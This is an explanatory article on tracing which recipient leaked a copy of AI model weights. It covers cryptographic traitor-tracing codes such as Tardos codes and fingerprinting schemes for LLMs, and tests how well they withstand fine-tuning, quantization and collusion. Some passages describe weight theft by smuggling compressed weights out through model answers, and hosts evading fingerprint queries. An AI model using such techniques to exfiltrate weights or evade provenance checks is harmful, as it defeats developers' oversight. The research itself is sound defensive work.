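# Traitor tracing for AI model weights: identifying which recipient leaked a copy

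## How traitor tracing works: from decryption keys to marked copies

Traitor tracing is the branch of cryptography that deals with leaks by authorized recipients. A distributor gives the same secret or file to many parties, one of them leaks it, and the distributor wants to find out which. Cryptographers first studied the problem for pay television, then for films, music and software. More recently, *BlackCATT* (2026) and *ZK-Trace* (2026) applied tracing methods to neural networks that several parties hold copies of.

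The weights of a neural network are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces. Anyone who has the weights file and knows the network's design can run the model without the developer's help. Developers still give copies to licensees who run the model on their own machines, testers who examine it, and cloud companies that host it. These recipients hold their copies lawfully, but researchers call a recipient who passes one on without permission a traitor. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a model this way. Unmarked copies are identical, so if one turns up on a public website, the file alone doesn't show which recipient it came from. The developer can make copies traceable only by putting a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each one before handing it over.

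### Tracing keys

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) posed the problem for broadcasts. A pay-television company sends one encrypted signal to everybody and gives its subscribers decoders that contain decryption keys. A dishonest subscriber can sell those keys to a pirate, who uses them to build more decoders. If all subscribers hold the same key, the key in a captured pirate decoder could have come from any of them. If every subscriber has a separate key, the company has to encrypt something separately for each one, which becomes unwieldy with a million subscribers.

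The 1994 solution lies between these extremes. Each subscriber gets a different set of keys, but the individual keys in it also belong to other subscribers. In *An Efficient Public Key Traitor Tracing Scheme*, Boneh and Franklin later compared each set to a watermark that identifies the decoder's owner.

The company generates a table of random keys with ℓ rows. Each subscriber gets one randomly chosen key from every row, and these ℓ keys form the subscriber's personal key. To send a stretch of programme, the company encrypts it with a fresh random key s, producing the cipher block. It then splits s into ℓ shares, random strings that give s when combined by exclusive-or (bit-by-bit addition without carrying), and encrypts each row's share separately under each key in that row. The encrypted shares form the enabling block, which accompanies the cipher block. A legitimate decoder decrypts one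 share per row, combines the shares into s and uses s to decrypt the programme. A decoder that lacks a key for even one row is missing a share, and the other shares reveal nothing about s.

Tracing relies on that last property. If c traitors pool their keys, they can mix them as they like, but their decoder needs a key from every row, so at least one traitor must have supplied ℓ/c keys or more. An innocent subscriber will also match some of the decoder's keys by chance. In the simplest version of the scheme, each row holds 2c² keys, so in a given row an innocent subscriber has a 1/(2c²) chance of sharing a key with one particular traitor and at most a 1/(2c) chance of sharing one with any of the c traitors. Even if the traitors picked keys to incriminate this subscriber, the expected number of matches would be at most ℓ/(2c), half the minimum for the traitor with the most matches. With two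 traitors and 100 rows, each row holds eight keys, some traitor matches at least 50 of the decoder's keys, and an innocent subscriber matches about 25 at most. The company accuses the subscriber with the most matches.

An innocent subscriber could still get a high count by chance, so the company needs enough rows to make that risk negligible. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues give the required number as 4c² log n for c traitors among n subscribers. With the logarithm to base 2, that is about 106 rows for two traitors among 100 subscribers. The number of encrypted shares rises steeply with the number of traitors, because each row also gets wider. For ten traitors among the same 100 subscribers, every enabling block contains roughly 530,000 encrypted shares.

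The company can learn which keys are inside a pirate decoder without opening it. It feeds the decoder enabling blocks with noise in place of the entries for certain keys and sees when decryption fails. This method, called black-box tracing, works only if the company can reset the decoder to its original state between trials, so a decoder that destroys itself when it detects a test would defeat it.

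*Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Naor and Pinkas, 1998) showed that the scheme becomes far more efficient if the company ignores decoders that work less than some fraction q of the time. It can ignore them because few people will pay for a decoder that fails in one minute out of ten. In the simplest threshold scheme, the company encrypts s under the keys of a single row, which it picks at random for each block. A decoder with keys for fewer than three-quarters of the rows then fails on more than a quarter of the blocks. The company also keeps the assignment of keys secret, so traitors cannot frame a chosen innocent customer, and each row needs only 4c keys instead of the 2c² in the original version.

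Naor and Pinkas compared schemes for a million subscribers, up to 1,000 traitors and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. The best earlier scheme needed about 21 million encrypted keys in the enabling block and 496 keys in each subscriber's decoder. The threshold scheme reduced the block to 4,000 encrypted keys but increased the number of keys in each decoder to 53,000. An intermediate design needed 64,500 encrypted keys in the block and 10,000 keys in each decoder.

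A year later, Boneh and Franklin replaced the table of keys with a system in which each private key is a different solution to the same equation. Traitors who pool their keys can make a new working key, or pirate key, only as a weighted combination of the old ones, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. As long as the coalition is no larger than the designer allowed for, the tracer can use an error-correcting code to identify every traitor whose key went into the pirate key, without ever accusing an innocent subscriber. This method requires more access than the earlier one, because the tracer must generally extract the pirate key from the decoder. The efficient black-box version assumes that the pirate built the decoder around a single key.

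### Why weights call for a different method

All of these schemes trace keys. A traitor could instead pass on the decrypted programme, which Naor and Pinkas said they did not try to prevent. They argued that this is seldom profitable, because a pirate television station is expensive and risky to run, and anyone who copies an online database has to keep the copy up to date. A decryption key, by contrast, is short, and its buyer can use it on everything the broadcaster sends from then on.

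With model weights, leaking the content is more practical than leaking a key. Someone who obtains the weights file can copy it once and use it indefinitely, without receiving anything more from the developer. If a developer sent out encrypted weights with a traceable key for each recipient, a traitor would leak the decrypted file instead, and the keys would not help identify the leaker.

The developer also can't disable a leaked file after tracing its source, whereas a broadcaster can disable a pirate decoder. Naor and Pinkas describe how a company can combine tracing with a method for excluding chosen subscribers. It identifies a traitor, excludes that traitor's keys from later broadcasts, and repeats this until the decoder stops working.

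Marking copies is therefore a better analogy for tracing weights than tracing decryption keys. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) worked out this approach for documents, music, video and software. The distributor gives each recipient a codeword, a string of symbols, and hides each symbol at a different place in that recipient's copy, such as a different scene in a film. When a copy leaks, the distributor reads the codeword from it and looks up the recipient.

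If one recipient leaks an unaltered copy, a few binary marks can identify the leaker. Seven marks give 128 combinations, enough to tell 100 recipients apart, and in general about log₂ n marks suffice for n recipients. The mathematics becomes difficult when recipients compare their copies before leaking one.

### The marking assumption

Suppose two recipients have the codewords 10110 and 10011. If they compare their files, they find differences at the third and fifth marks, where they can write whatever they like. Their copies agree at the first, second and fourth marks, so they cannot tell those marks from the rest of the data. Boneh and Shaw formalized this as the marking assumption, under which a coalition cannot change a mark on which all its copies agree.

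This assumption concerns how well the marks are hidden, and the theorems about codes apply only where it holds. A film pirate who degraded every scene to remove any possible marks would spoil the film. But a recipient of model weights can alter all of them at once by training the model further, and may even improve it for some purpose. Experiments are needed to test whether the assumption still holds after such training.

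Even under this assumption, Boneh and Shaw showed that no code can trace coalitions with certainty. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, describes a short argument for this as a "majority" approach. Take three recipients, A, B and C, and form the word that has, at each position, the bit that at least two of their codewords share. A and B could have produced this word, because it has their common bit wherever their copies agree, and they could write either bit wherever their copies differ. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. If a copy with this word turns up, any of the three pairs may be guilty. No recipient belongs to all three pairs, so whoever the distributor accuses may be innocent.

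The result depends on what a coalition can do at the places where its copies differ. Škorić and colleagues list codes that trace with certainty when each mark can take many values and colluders can only choose among the values they hold. But the number of values needed soon becomes impractical, and the majority argument always applies to binary marks. A distributor who uses binary marks therefore has to accept a small probability of error and choose how small it should be.

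Boneh and Shaw's own code shows how a distributor can trace with such a small error. For five recipients it has four blocks of marks, each d marks long:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1…1 | 1…1 | 1…1 | 1…1 |
| 2 | 0…0 | 1…1 | 1…1 | 1…1 |
| 3 | 0…0 | 0…0 | 1…1 | 1…1 |
| 4 | 0…0 | 0…0 | 0…0 | 1…1 |
| 5 | 0…0 | 0…0 | 0…0 | 0…0 |

The distributor shuffles all the positions in a secret order before embedding them. Blocks 2 and 3 differ only in recipient 3's bits. If recipient 3 is innocent, the traitors have not seen those bits and cannot tell marks in block 2 from marks in block 3, so the two blocks will end up with about the same number of ones whatever they do. A clear jump between blocks 2 and 3 therefore implicates recipient 3. The traitors all have zeros throughout block 1 if recipient 1 is innocent, and ones throughout block 4 if recipient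 5 is innocent, and they cannot change either. If both are innocent, the number of ones has to jump somewhere as it rises from zero in block 1 to d in block 4.

The main drawback of this code is its length. For c + 1 recipients, it needs on the order of c³ log(1/ε) marks, where ε is the error probability, and Peikert and colleagues proved that a better analysis of the code could not lower this requirement. Used directly for 100 recipients with a one-in-a-million error probability, the code needs tens of millions of marks, although it withstands coalitions of any size. Boneh and Shaw also combined it with other codes to serve large populations in which coalitions have at most c members, with a length proportional to c⁴.

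### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the code length to the order of c² log(n/ε), roughly the square root of what Boneh and Shaw's codes need, and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor. His construction is also simpler than theirs. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, describe a version that uses a scoring rule from Škorić's group.

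For each of m positions, the distributor draws a secret bias p between 0 and 1. The distribution favours values close to the two ends, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)) and a small cutoff near 0 and 1. Each recipient's bit at that position is then an independent coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. When a copy leaks, the distributor reads its m bits and scores every recipient, position by position:

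| | Leaked copy has 1 | Leaked copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient has 1 | +√((1−p)/p) | −√((1−p)/p) |
| Recipient has 0 | −√(p/(1−p)) | +√(p/(1−p)) |

The distributor adds up the scores and accuses every recipient whose total exceeds a threshold.

The rule gives the most weight to rare matches. At a position with p = 0.1, only one recipient in ten has a 1. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, each recipient who also has it gains 3 points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's bit came from a separate coin toss, so their expected score at this position is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, and the variance is 1. After m positions, an innocent recipient's total therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √m.

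The traitors' totals tend to rise because the leaked copy is made of their bits. A large coalition together scores about 2/π (0.64) points per position, almost regardless of how its members mix their copies, so over m positions each of the c traitors averages about 2m/(πc) points. This signal grows in proportion to m/c and the noise in proportion to √m, so the code length must grow as c², which means a coalition twice as large needs a code four times as long.

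The same comparison gives the constant. If the totals follow a normal distribution, an innocent recipient's total has less than an ε/n chance of being more than √(2 ln(n/ε)) standard deviations above zero, which keeps the chance of accusing anyone innocent below ε. Setting the average traitor's total equal to that distance gives m = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε). For ten traitors among 100 recipients and an ε of one in a million, m is about 9,100. Innocent totals then have a standard deviation of 95, and the average traitor scores about 580, six standard deviations above zero. At least one of the ten must reach the average, but the others may stay below the threshold, so the code is guaranteed to find at least one member of a coalition but not all of them.

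Turning this estimate into a proof takes more marks, and how many more has occupied the field since 2003. Tardos's original proof had a factor of 100 in front of c² ln(n/ε). Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, reduced it to π², about a tenth of that, and argued that half as much would do in most cases. For 100 recipients and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, the main results compare as follows:

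| Factor | Where it applies | Marks for 3 traitors | Marks for 10 traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Tardos's original construction | 16,600 | 184,000 |
| 23.79 | Proof by Laarhoven and de Weger for all coalitions of two or more | 3,900 | 43,800 |
| π² ≈ 9.87 | Proof by Škorić and colleagues for large coalitions | 1,600 | 18,200 |
| π²/2 ≈ 4.93 | Limit for very large coalitions | 820 | 9,100 |

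The commonly quoted figures of 1,600 and 18,200 need some care because, as Laarhoven and de Weger point out, the proof behind π² covers only the limit of large coalitions, and three is not large. A developer who wants a guarantee against three traitors should plan for 3,900 marks, though 1,600 is a reasonable estimate of what would work in practice. For large coalitions, there is little room for improvement. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013) reports that no scheme of any kind can get the factor below 2 in that case.

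### Choices the developer has to make

The length formula depends on a maximum coalition size, which the developer has to set without knowing who will collude. Drawing the biases from a short list of values designed for c traitors gives much shorter codes when c is small. For two traitors, the list has a single value, p = ½, so each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. *Worst Case Attacks Against Binary Probabilistic Traitor Tracing Codes* (Furon and Pérez-Freire, 2009) shows that if the real number of traitors differs from the expected one, a tracer who scores recipients one at a time may be unable to make any reliable accusation, however long the code. Tardos's continuous distribution needs more marks, but tracing becomes less reliable only gradually as the coalition grows past the expected size.

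Scoring whole groups of recipients together avoids most of this problem, but Furon and Pérez-Freire rejected it because it required too much computation. They estimated that with four traitors among 100,000 users, the fastest computer of 2009 would have needed months. This objection is much weaker for model weights, where the list of recipients may be short. There are only about 3.9 million ways to choose four suspects out of 100, which a laptop can work through. For groups of ten, the number rises to 17 trillion, and the amount of computation becomes a problem again.

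The distributor must also keep the biases and codewords secret. Traitors who knew them could shift suspicion onto somebody else by choosing which bit to use wherever their copies differ. This secrecy means that only the distributor can forge evidence against a recipient.

Škorić and colleagues treat false accusations as far more serious than missed traitors, since a system that sometimes accuses the innocent makes all its accusations doubtful. They accept a higher chance of missing a traitor because a film studio whose customer leaks repeatedly can gather evidence over many films. An AI developer may see only one leak of one model, so it has more reason to want the first attempt to succeed. Fortunately, the code length depends only weakly on the probability of a miss, so reducing that probability adds little length.

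Codes of this length are practical only if a copy can hold that many marks. Škorić and colleagues estimate that a typical video system holds about seven bits per minute. At that rate, 1,600 marks take nearly four hours of film and 18,200 take 43 hours. A weights file with billions of numbers has far more places to put a mark, but *ZK-Trace* reports an accuracy loss of about five percentage points with a tracing code of only 512 bits in each copy's weights.

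## Putting a distinct mark in each copy, and whether it survives fine-tuning

To use a tracing code, the developer has to write each recipient's codeword into that recipient's copy of the neural network and read it back from whatever turns up after a leak. Many published marks for neural networks solve the easier problem of showing whose model it is. These ownership watermarks are the same in every copy, so they can't show who leaked the model. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recall that Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, and that it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. An ownership watermark would have confirmed that the files came from Meta, but only fingerprints, which differ from copy to copy, could have shown which researcher's copy had leaked.

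A developer that has the leaked file can read the fingerprint from the weights, which is called white-box tracing. If the leaked model runs on a private server, the developer sees only its answers and has to read the fingerprint from those, which is called black-box tracing. Researchers disagree about which situation to prepare for. Liu and colleagues expect developers to obtain the weights eventually, through a court order or on the grey market, and treat black-box results as supporting evidence. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that white-box access is impractical in a lawsuit, because a company could falsely claim to own a competitor's weights to gain access to them.

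### Writing a codeword into the weights

Suppose the developer picks a million weights to carry the mark. For each bit of the codeword, it draws a secret direction, a random list of a million plus and minus signs. To write a 1, it shifts each weight slightly up or down according to its sign in the list, and to write a 0, it does the opposite. All the bits share the same million weights, so each weight moves by the sum of many small shifts.

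To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign in that bit's list and adds up the results, an operation called correlation. The shifts for that bit then all have the same sign and add up, while the original weights and the shifts for other bits mostly cancel because they are unrelated to the list. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0.

Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, introduced fingerprints for neural networks with a variant of this method. Instead of adding the shifts directly, they fine-tuned each copy (trained it further) to minimize

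L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)

where L₀ is the ordinary training loss, w is a list of averaged weights from one layer, X is a secret random matrix, f is the recipient's fingerprint and γ sets the strength of the mark. The mean squared error (MSE) is smallest when multiplying w by X gives f, so the training arrives at weights that encode the codeword and still perform the original task.

The researchers tested 31-bit codewords for 31 users in two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. Accuracy on the photographs was 91.85% before marking and 92.03% after. Tracing still worked after the marked classifiers were fine-tuned, and the codewords stayed readable even when the researchers set so many weights to zero that the classifiers performed worse. However, these networks are tiny by current standards, and every copy needed its own training run.

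### A forensic watermark against weight theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a mark of this type on a large language model. Their attacker is an intruder rather than a dishonest licensee, who has already broken into a server that runs the model and smuggles the weights out over the network, hidden inside ordinary-looking answers. They found that this attacker could compress the weights 16 to 100 times if willing to repair the model afterwards with further training, which would cut the theft from months to days. Of the three defences they studied, they preferred a forensic watermark, which they called "both effective and cheap".

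The watermark is a 128-bit message that records when and where a server loaded its copy of the weights. An error-correcting code expands the message to 511 bits, and padding brings it to 640. The defender adds each bit to one layer along a secret direction made of random signs. This shifts each marked weight by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights that carry the mark. To read a bit, the defender multiplies the marked weights by that bit's signs and adds up the results. The shifts contribute R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R to the sum, and the original weights contribute noise with a standard deviation of σ√R, so the signal is six times the standard deviation of the noise.

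Before adding the mark, the defender also runs 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text through the model to calculate which direction of change in the marked weights would most affect the model's performance. The defender then removes the mark's component in that direction, which reduces interference between the mark and later fine-tuning.

The defence takes little compute, since computing the mark takes 0.1 seconds on one A100 graphics processor once the weights and data are in memory. The evidence that it is effective is weaker. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates, read fewer than 3% of the bits wrongly, and recovered the whole message. But the attacker they consider needs 50 million to a billion tokens to repair a compressed model, which is at least 40 times as much training, and they did not test the mark after compression.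 They also did not test deliberate removal, and they assumed that other layers would behave like the one they marked. The margin for error is also narrow. The error-correcting code has 64 check bits, enough to correct about seven errors, but 3% of 511 bits is about 15. Recovery at that error rate would depend on the defender using the fact that 319 of the bits are known padding.

This watermark distinguishes individual copies by time and place instead of by recipient. A developer could put a recipient's number in the same 128 bits, which would be enough to identify one leaker acting alone. A code that resists coalitions needs many more bits, and each bit disturbs the weights further. Because the shifts have random signs, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of bits. If a million weights carry 640 bits at this strength, a typical weight moves by 15% of σ.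 With 3,900 bits, enough to guarantee tracing three traitors among 100 recipients, it moves by 37% of σ.

### Marking thousands of copies without retraining

Liu and colleagues designed their fingerprints for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Each recipient has a codeword with 16 positions, and each position holds one of four symbols. For each of the 64 combinations of position and symbol, the developer trains one adapter, a small set of weight changes that makes the router send a secret trigger phrase to a particular, rarely used expert. The developer produces a recipient's copy by adding the 16 adapters for that recipient's codeword to the original weights, with no further training.

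A developer who has the leaked weights can enter the triggers and see which experts the router picks. The developer can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which adapters explain the difference. In unmodified copies, this calculation gave a coefficient above 0.9998 for adapters that were present and 0.0001 for the others. Both methods identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 licensees.

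The change in routing also affects the model's answers, so the developer can compare a leaked copy's answers with those of candidate copies it assembles itself. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords using 128 queries per copy and only the text of the answers. Across five models, the marked copies kept an average of 96.9% of the original accuracy, but one model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%.

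### Teaching each copy secret answers

Most black-box marks are key-response pairs, each made up of a prompt and the unusual answer that the marked model gives to it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) calls each pair a fingerprint, but a pair that the developer puts in every copy can only show who owns the model. To identify which recipient leaked a copy, the developer has to put a different set of pairs in each recipient's copy.

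The choice of pairs involves a conflict. Models learn random strings of words as keys with little damage, but anyone running the model can recognize and block such strange queries. Ordinary English sentences look like users' queries, but training a model to follow them with random words damages its performance. Nasery and colleagues therefore choose responses that are unusual but still sensible, with a method they call Perinucleus sampling:

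1. The developer has a language model write the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, which becomes the key.
2. It ranks all possible next tokens by the probability that the original model gives them.
3. It sets aside the most likely tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, known as the nucleus.
4. It picks the response at random from the next three tokens.

One of their keys is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The marked model continues with "as" instead of the obvious next word, "in". On average, the original model gave the chosen responses a probability of 1.4%.

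The developer then fine-tunes the model on the pairs, with two measures to limit the damage. After each training step, it replaces the weights with a weighted average of the new weights (25%) and the original ones (75%). It also uses text generated by the original model for a quarter of the training data.

With this method, Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. To measure persistence, they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and counted the pairs for which the secret response was still the most likely next token. Over 60% of 8,192 pairs survived. The results for 1,024 pairs show how much depends on the choice of responses and on the protective measures, or regularization:

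| Responses to English keys | Regularized training | Benchmark score | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Regularization raises the Perinucleus model's benchmark score by three points but lowers its persistence by 20 percentage points. Nasery and colleagues chose their settings for the best benchmark score, and a developer who cares more about tracing could choose differently. Adding pairs makes this trade-off worse, because a model whose weights must stay close to the original learns each pair less firmly when there are more of them. Later training then erases a larger share of the pairs, though the total number that survive still rises.

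### How often an unmarked model would match

An unmarked model may give some of the secret responses by chance. Since the developer picks each response at random from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, a model that never saw the pairs has at most a 1/k chance of matching any one of them. If the developer sends M keys and requires more than m matches, where m is larger than M/k, the false-positive rate is at most

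exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

The experiments used k = 3. With that value, 100 keys and a threshold of 60 matches, m − M/k is 26.7 and the bound is exp(−14.2), or about one in 1.5 million. A copy that had kept 77% of its pairs would produce about 77 matches, well above the threshold. With ten keys and a threshold of six, the bound is 24%, which is too high to be useful. Ten keys still worked well in tests that included 14 unmarked public models, because most such models gave the secret responses much less often than one time in three.

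The bound concerns whether a model contains the pairs at all. A developer tracing a leak may already know that the model is its own, and needs the probability that the test identifies the wrong recipient. The bound can still help if no two recipients share a pair. The leaked copy wasn't trained on an innocent recipient's pairs, so each innocent recipient has at most a one in 1.5 million chance of reaching the threshold. With 100 recipients, the chance that any innocent one reaches it is at most about one in 15,000. If recipients share pairs, as Nasery and colleagues recommend for resisting coalitions, the leaked copy will answer some of an innocent recipient's keys correctly because the developer trained it to, and the bound doesn't cover those matches.

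### What ordinary modifications do to the marks

Fine-tuning changes weights to suit new data, and there is no reason to expect these changes to line up with a secret random direction. A white-box mark should therefore survive unless the weights change a lot. *LineageMark* (2026), a white-box scheme for marking several contributors to one model, kept its marks intact through five kinds of fine-tuning. But this was an easy test, because all five either train only a small part of the model or add new parameters to it.

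A key-response pair is more fragile because it depends on the model's most likely answer to one prompt. Nasery and colleagues found that persistence fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples. Training on mathematics problems did less damage, perhaps because they resemble the keys less. The 77% figure is therefore specific to one dataset, and training on a recipient's own data could erase more or fewer pairs. Liu and colleagues' marks survived better. After fine-tuning, at least 98% of symbols were readable from the routing and all of them from the answers, but the fine-tuning lasted only 300 steps with two examples each.

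Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller. White-box correlation adds up contributions from many weights, so it weakens gradually as weights are removed. *LineageMark*'s marks survived the random removal of 40% of the weights but deteriorated when more were removed. Black-box marks can survive if pruning preserves the model's behaviour. *VertMark* (2026), an ownership watermark that relies on trigger words, withstood the removal of the smallest weights.

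Where a mark is read from can matter more than whether it is white-box or black-box. When Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could read only 69–77% of the symbols from the routing, because the marks use rarely chosen experts. Removing half lowered the share to 33–59%, and they could correctly identify only 12–73% of copies among 10,000 licensees, depending on the model. The adapters were still in the other weights, and reading them there identified every copy.

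Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often four or eight instead of 16. The rounding errors are about as likely to go against a secret direction as along it, so they mostly cancel in white-box reading. All of *LineageMark*'s marks remained fully readable at eight bits and over 90% readable at four. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 84% of symbols from a model's answers after rounding the marked weights to four bits. *VertMark* became much weaker at four bits in several settings, but its text-generating models also lost much of their usefulness. *EmbTracker* (2026), which gives each participant in the joint training of a language model a separate black-box mark, reports that its marks withstand quantization and lose little from fine-tuning.

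These results mean that the marking assumption doesn't hold exactly for model weights. A single recipient can change some marks through ordinary use, without comparing their copy with anyone else's, so a tracing code must be longer to tolerate the errors. In Tardos's scheme, misreading a bit reverses the sign of everyone's score at that position. If 10% of bits flip at random, the traitors' average score falls by 20%, and the code needs about 1.6 times as many marks to compensate.

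### When the suspect controls the answers

The developer can read a white-box mark on its own computer, but a black-box test passes through the suspect's server, where even routine settings can interfere. Many hosts add a fixed instruction to every query, and in Nasery and colleagues' tests this cut the detection rate from 99% to 55%. Including such instructions in the original fingerprint training restored the rate to over 98%.

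Each test also reveals its queries, which is a more lasting problem. Once a developer has used a key, other hosts can learn of it and filter it out. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a key becomes useless after one test, which is one of their main reasons for inserting thousands. If each test uses 100 queries, 1,024 pairs are enough for only ten tests. Giving each host different pairs helps, because exposing one host's keys leaves the others' intact.

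Having many keys does not help if the host can suppress responses to keys it has never seen. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten black-box schemes against hosts trying to evade detection. The test queries failed 94–100% of the time for nine of the schemes, including Perinucleus, and 65% of the time for the tenth, while the models stayed useful to ordinary users.

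*iSeal* is designed to make black-box tests work even when the suspect sees the queries and edits the answers. A trusted registration authority generates a secret key and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that turns ordinary text into unreadable strings. The developer trains its model to turn these strings back into the original text, with error-correcting symbols added. The encoder is kept outside the model, so a thief who steals the weights does not get it. To test a suspect, a judge encodes a text not used in earlier tests, sends the encoded string to the suspect's model and measures how similar the corrected answer is to the original text. An exact match is not required, so the test still works if the suspect changes a few words.

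Xiong and colleagues tested *iSeal* on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters and report a 100% success rate against more than ten attacks. In one group of tests, the thief obtained a query and its answer from an earlier case and trained the model to forget them. Two older schemes lost most of their marks within a few rounds of this training, while *iSeal* kept working. It also withstood deleted words, added words, synonyms and paraphrasing. Encoders with the wrong secret key never triggered a match, even when the key was almost right.

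The damage to the models varied. On a language-understanding benchmark, the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model fell from 60% to 59%, but that of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 64% to 55%. The encoded queries also look nothing like ordinary language, and Nasery and colleagues rejected random strings as keys for the same reason. If a host refused to answer the queries, the judge would have nothing to decode.

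*iSeal* verifies ownership but does not identify a recipient. The tests with wrong keys suggest that a developer could adapt it by giving each recipient's copy a separate secret key. Each copy would then need its own fine-tuning run, which takes about five minutes on one A100 for a 13-billion-parameter model. The judge would also have to try each recipient's encoder in turn.

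## When several recipients combine their copies

A coalition of recipients can combine its copies in three main ways. Its members can average the corresponding weights to make one new model. They can assemble a model from parts, for example by taking each layer from a randomly chosen member's copy. Or they can keep the copies separate, run every query through all of them, and compare the answers before replying. A single dishonest customer could do any of this after obtaining two copies under different names.

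The marking assumption, that marks shared by all the copies survive, fits the last two methods reasonably well. A layer taken from one copy carries that copy's marks, and the recipients can't tell a marked answer from an ordinary one if every copy gives it. Averaging fits less well because it can produce values that none of the copies contained.

### What averaging does to a mark

The effect is easiest to predict for white-box marks that shift the weights along secret directions. If each recipient's mark has a separate direction, averaging K copies reduces each mark to 1/K of its original strength. The forensic watermark of Brown and colleagues starts at six times the noise. Averaging three copies with separate marks of that strength would reduce each mark to twice the noise, and averaging six would reduce each to the level of the noise. But most of this noise comes from the original weights,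 which a developer who still has them can subtract before reading the mark.

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) gives each recipient a direction at right angles to everyone else's and measures how closely a leaked model's weights line up with each one. When c traitors average their copies, the total strength of the marks also falls, and the measurement divides by that total, so each traitor scores 1/√c instead of 1/c. With six traitors, each scores 0.41, while innocent recipients score about zero. In tests with up to six traitors, the method identified all of them, even after they had pruned the averaged model.

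When recipients' copies use the same directions and differ only in their codewords, averaging the copies preserves the full shift for any bit they all share. If two copies disagree on a bit, their shifts cancel. If three copies split two to one, a third of the shift remains in the majority's direction.

Tests on image generators fit this pattern. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, gave each copy a random 48-bit fingerprint that a separate network can read from any picture the copy produces. They then averaged groups of copies and measured how many bits of each member's fingerprint still matched. The middle column below shows the match to expect if the average takes the majority's bit at each position and a random bit in a tie:

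| Copies averaged | Expected from a majority vote | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 5 | 69% | 71% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 59% | 59% |

The close agreement suggests that the marking assumption roughly held, so a tracing code could in principle identify the coalition's members. But 48 bits are far too few for such a code, even against three traitors.

Learned responses are less predictable, because a model's answer to a query does not change in proportion to its weights. Nasery and colleagues averaged a language model that contained 1,024 key-response pairs with models that contained none. The averaged model kept 61–74% of the pairs when the two had equal weight, but only 11–12% when the marked model made up a fifth of the average. They did not average two marked copies, but a pair held by only one member of a coalition would be diluted in a similar way.

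### Tardos codes in image classifiers

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also used Tardos's codes for black-box tracing, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained each recipient's copy on the same 1,000 trigger images of random noise, but with different digit labels. These labels form the recipient's codeword, so each symbol in the codeword can take ten values instead of two. Scoring works as in the binary code.

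Sharing the triggers saves queries because each answer is evidence about every recipient. Finding one leaker among 100 recipients took 18 queries on average, compared with 600 when each recipient had separate triggers. The developer can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which keeps the remaining triggers secret for later cases.

When the researchers averaged copies, the new network sometimes gave a trigger a label that no member's copy had learned, which violates the marking assumption. This happened for 4% of triggers with two colluders and 6% with six. Fine-tuning the averaged network raised the share to about 15%, and setting 80% of its weights to zero raised it to about 30%. The developer could compensate by making more queries, and still identified a member of every coalition tested. However, tracing worked only if all copies had started from the same initial weights.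 A developer who marks copies of one finished model meets this condition.

The method failed when the researchers applied it to federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy and sends the changes to a central server, the aggregator, which combines them and returns an updated copy. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024), the aggregator marked the copies of 100 participants. Each copy learned its labels perfectly, but tracing missed 99.4% of the two-member coalitions that averaged their copies and all of the six-member ones.

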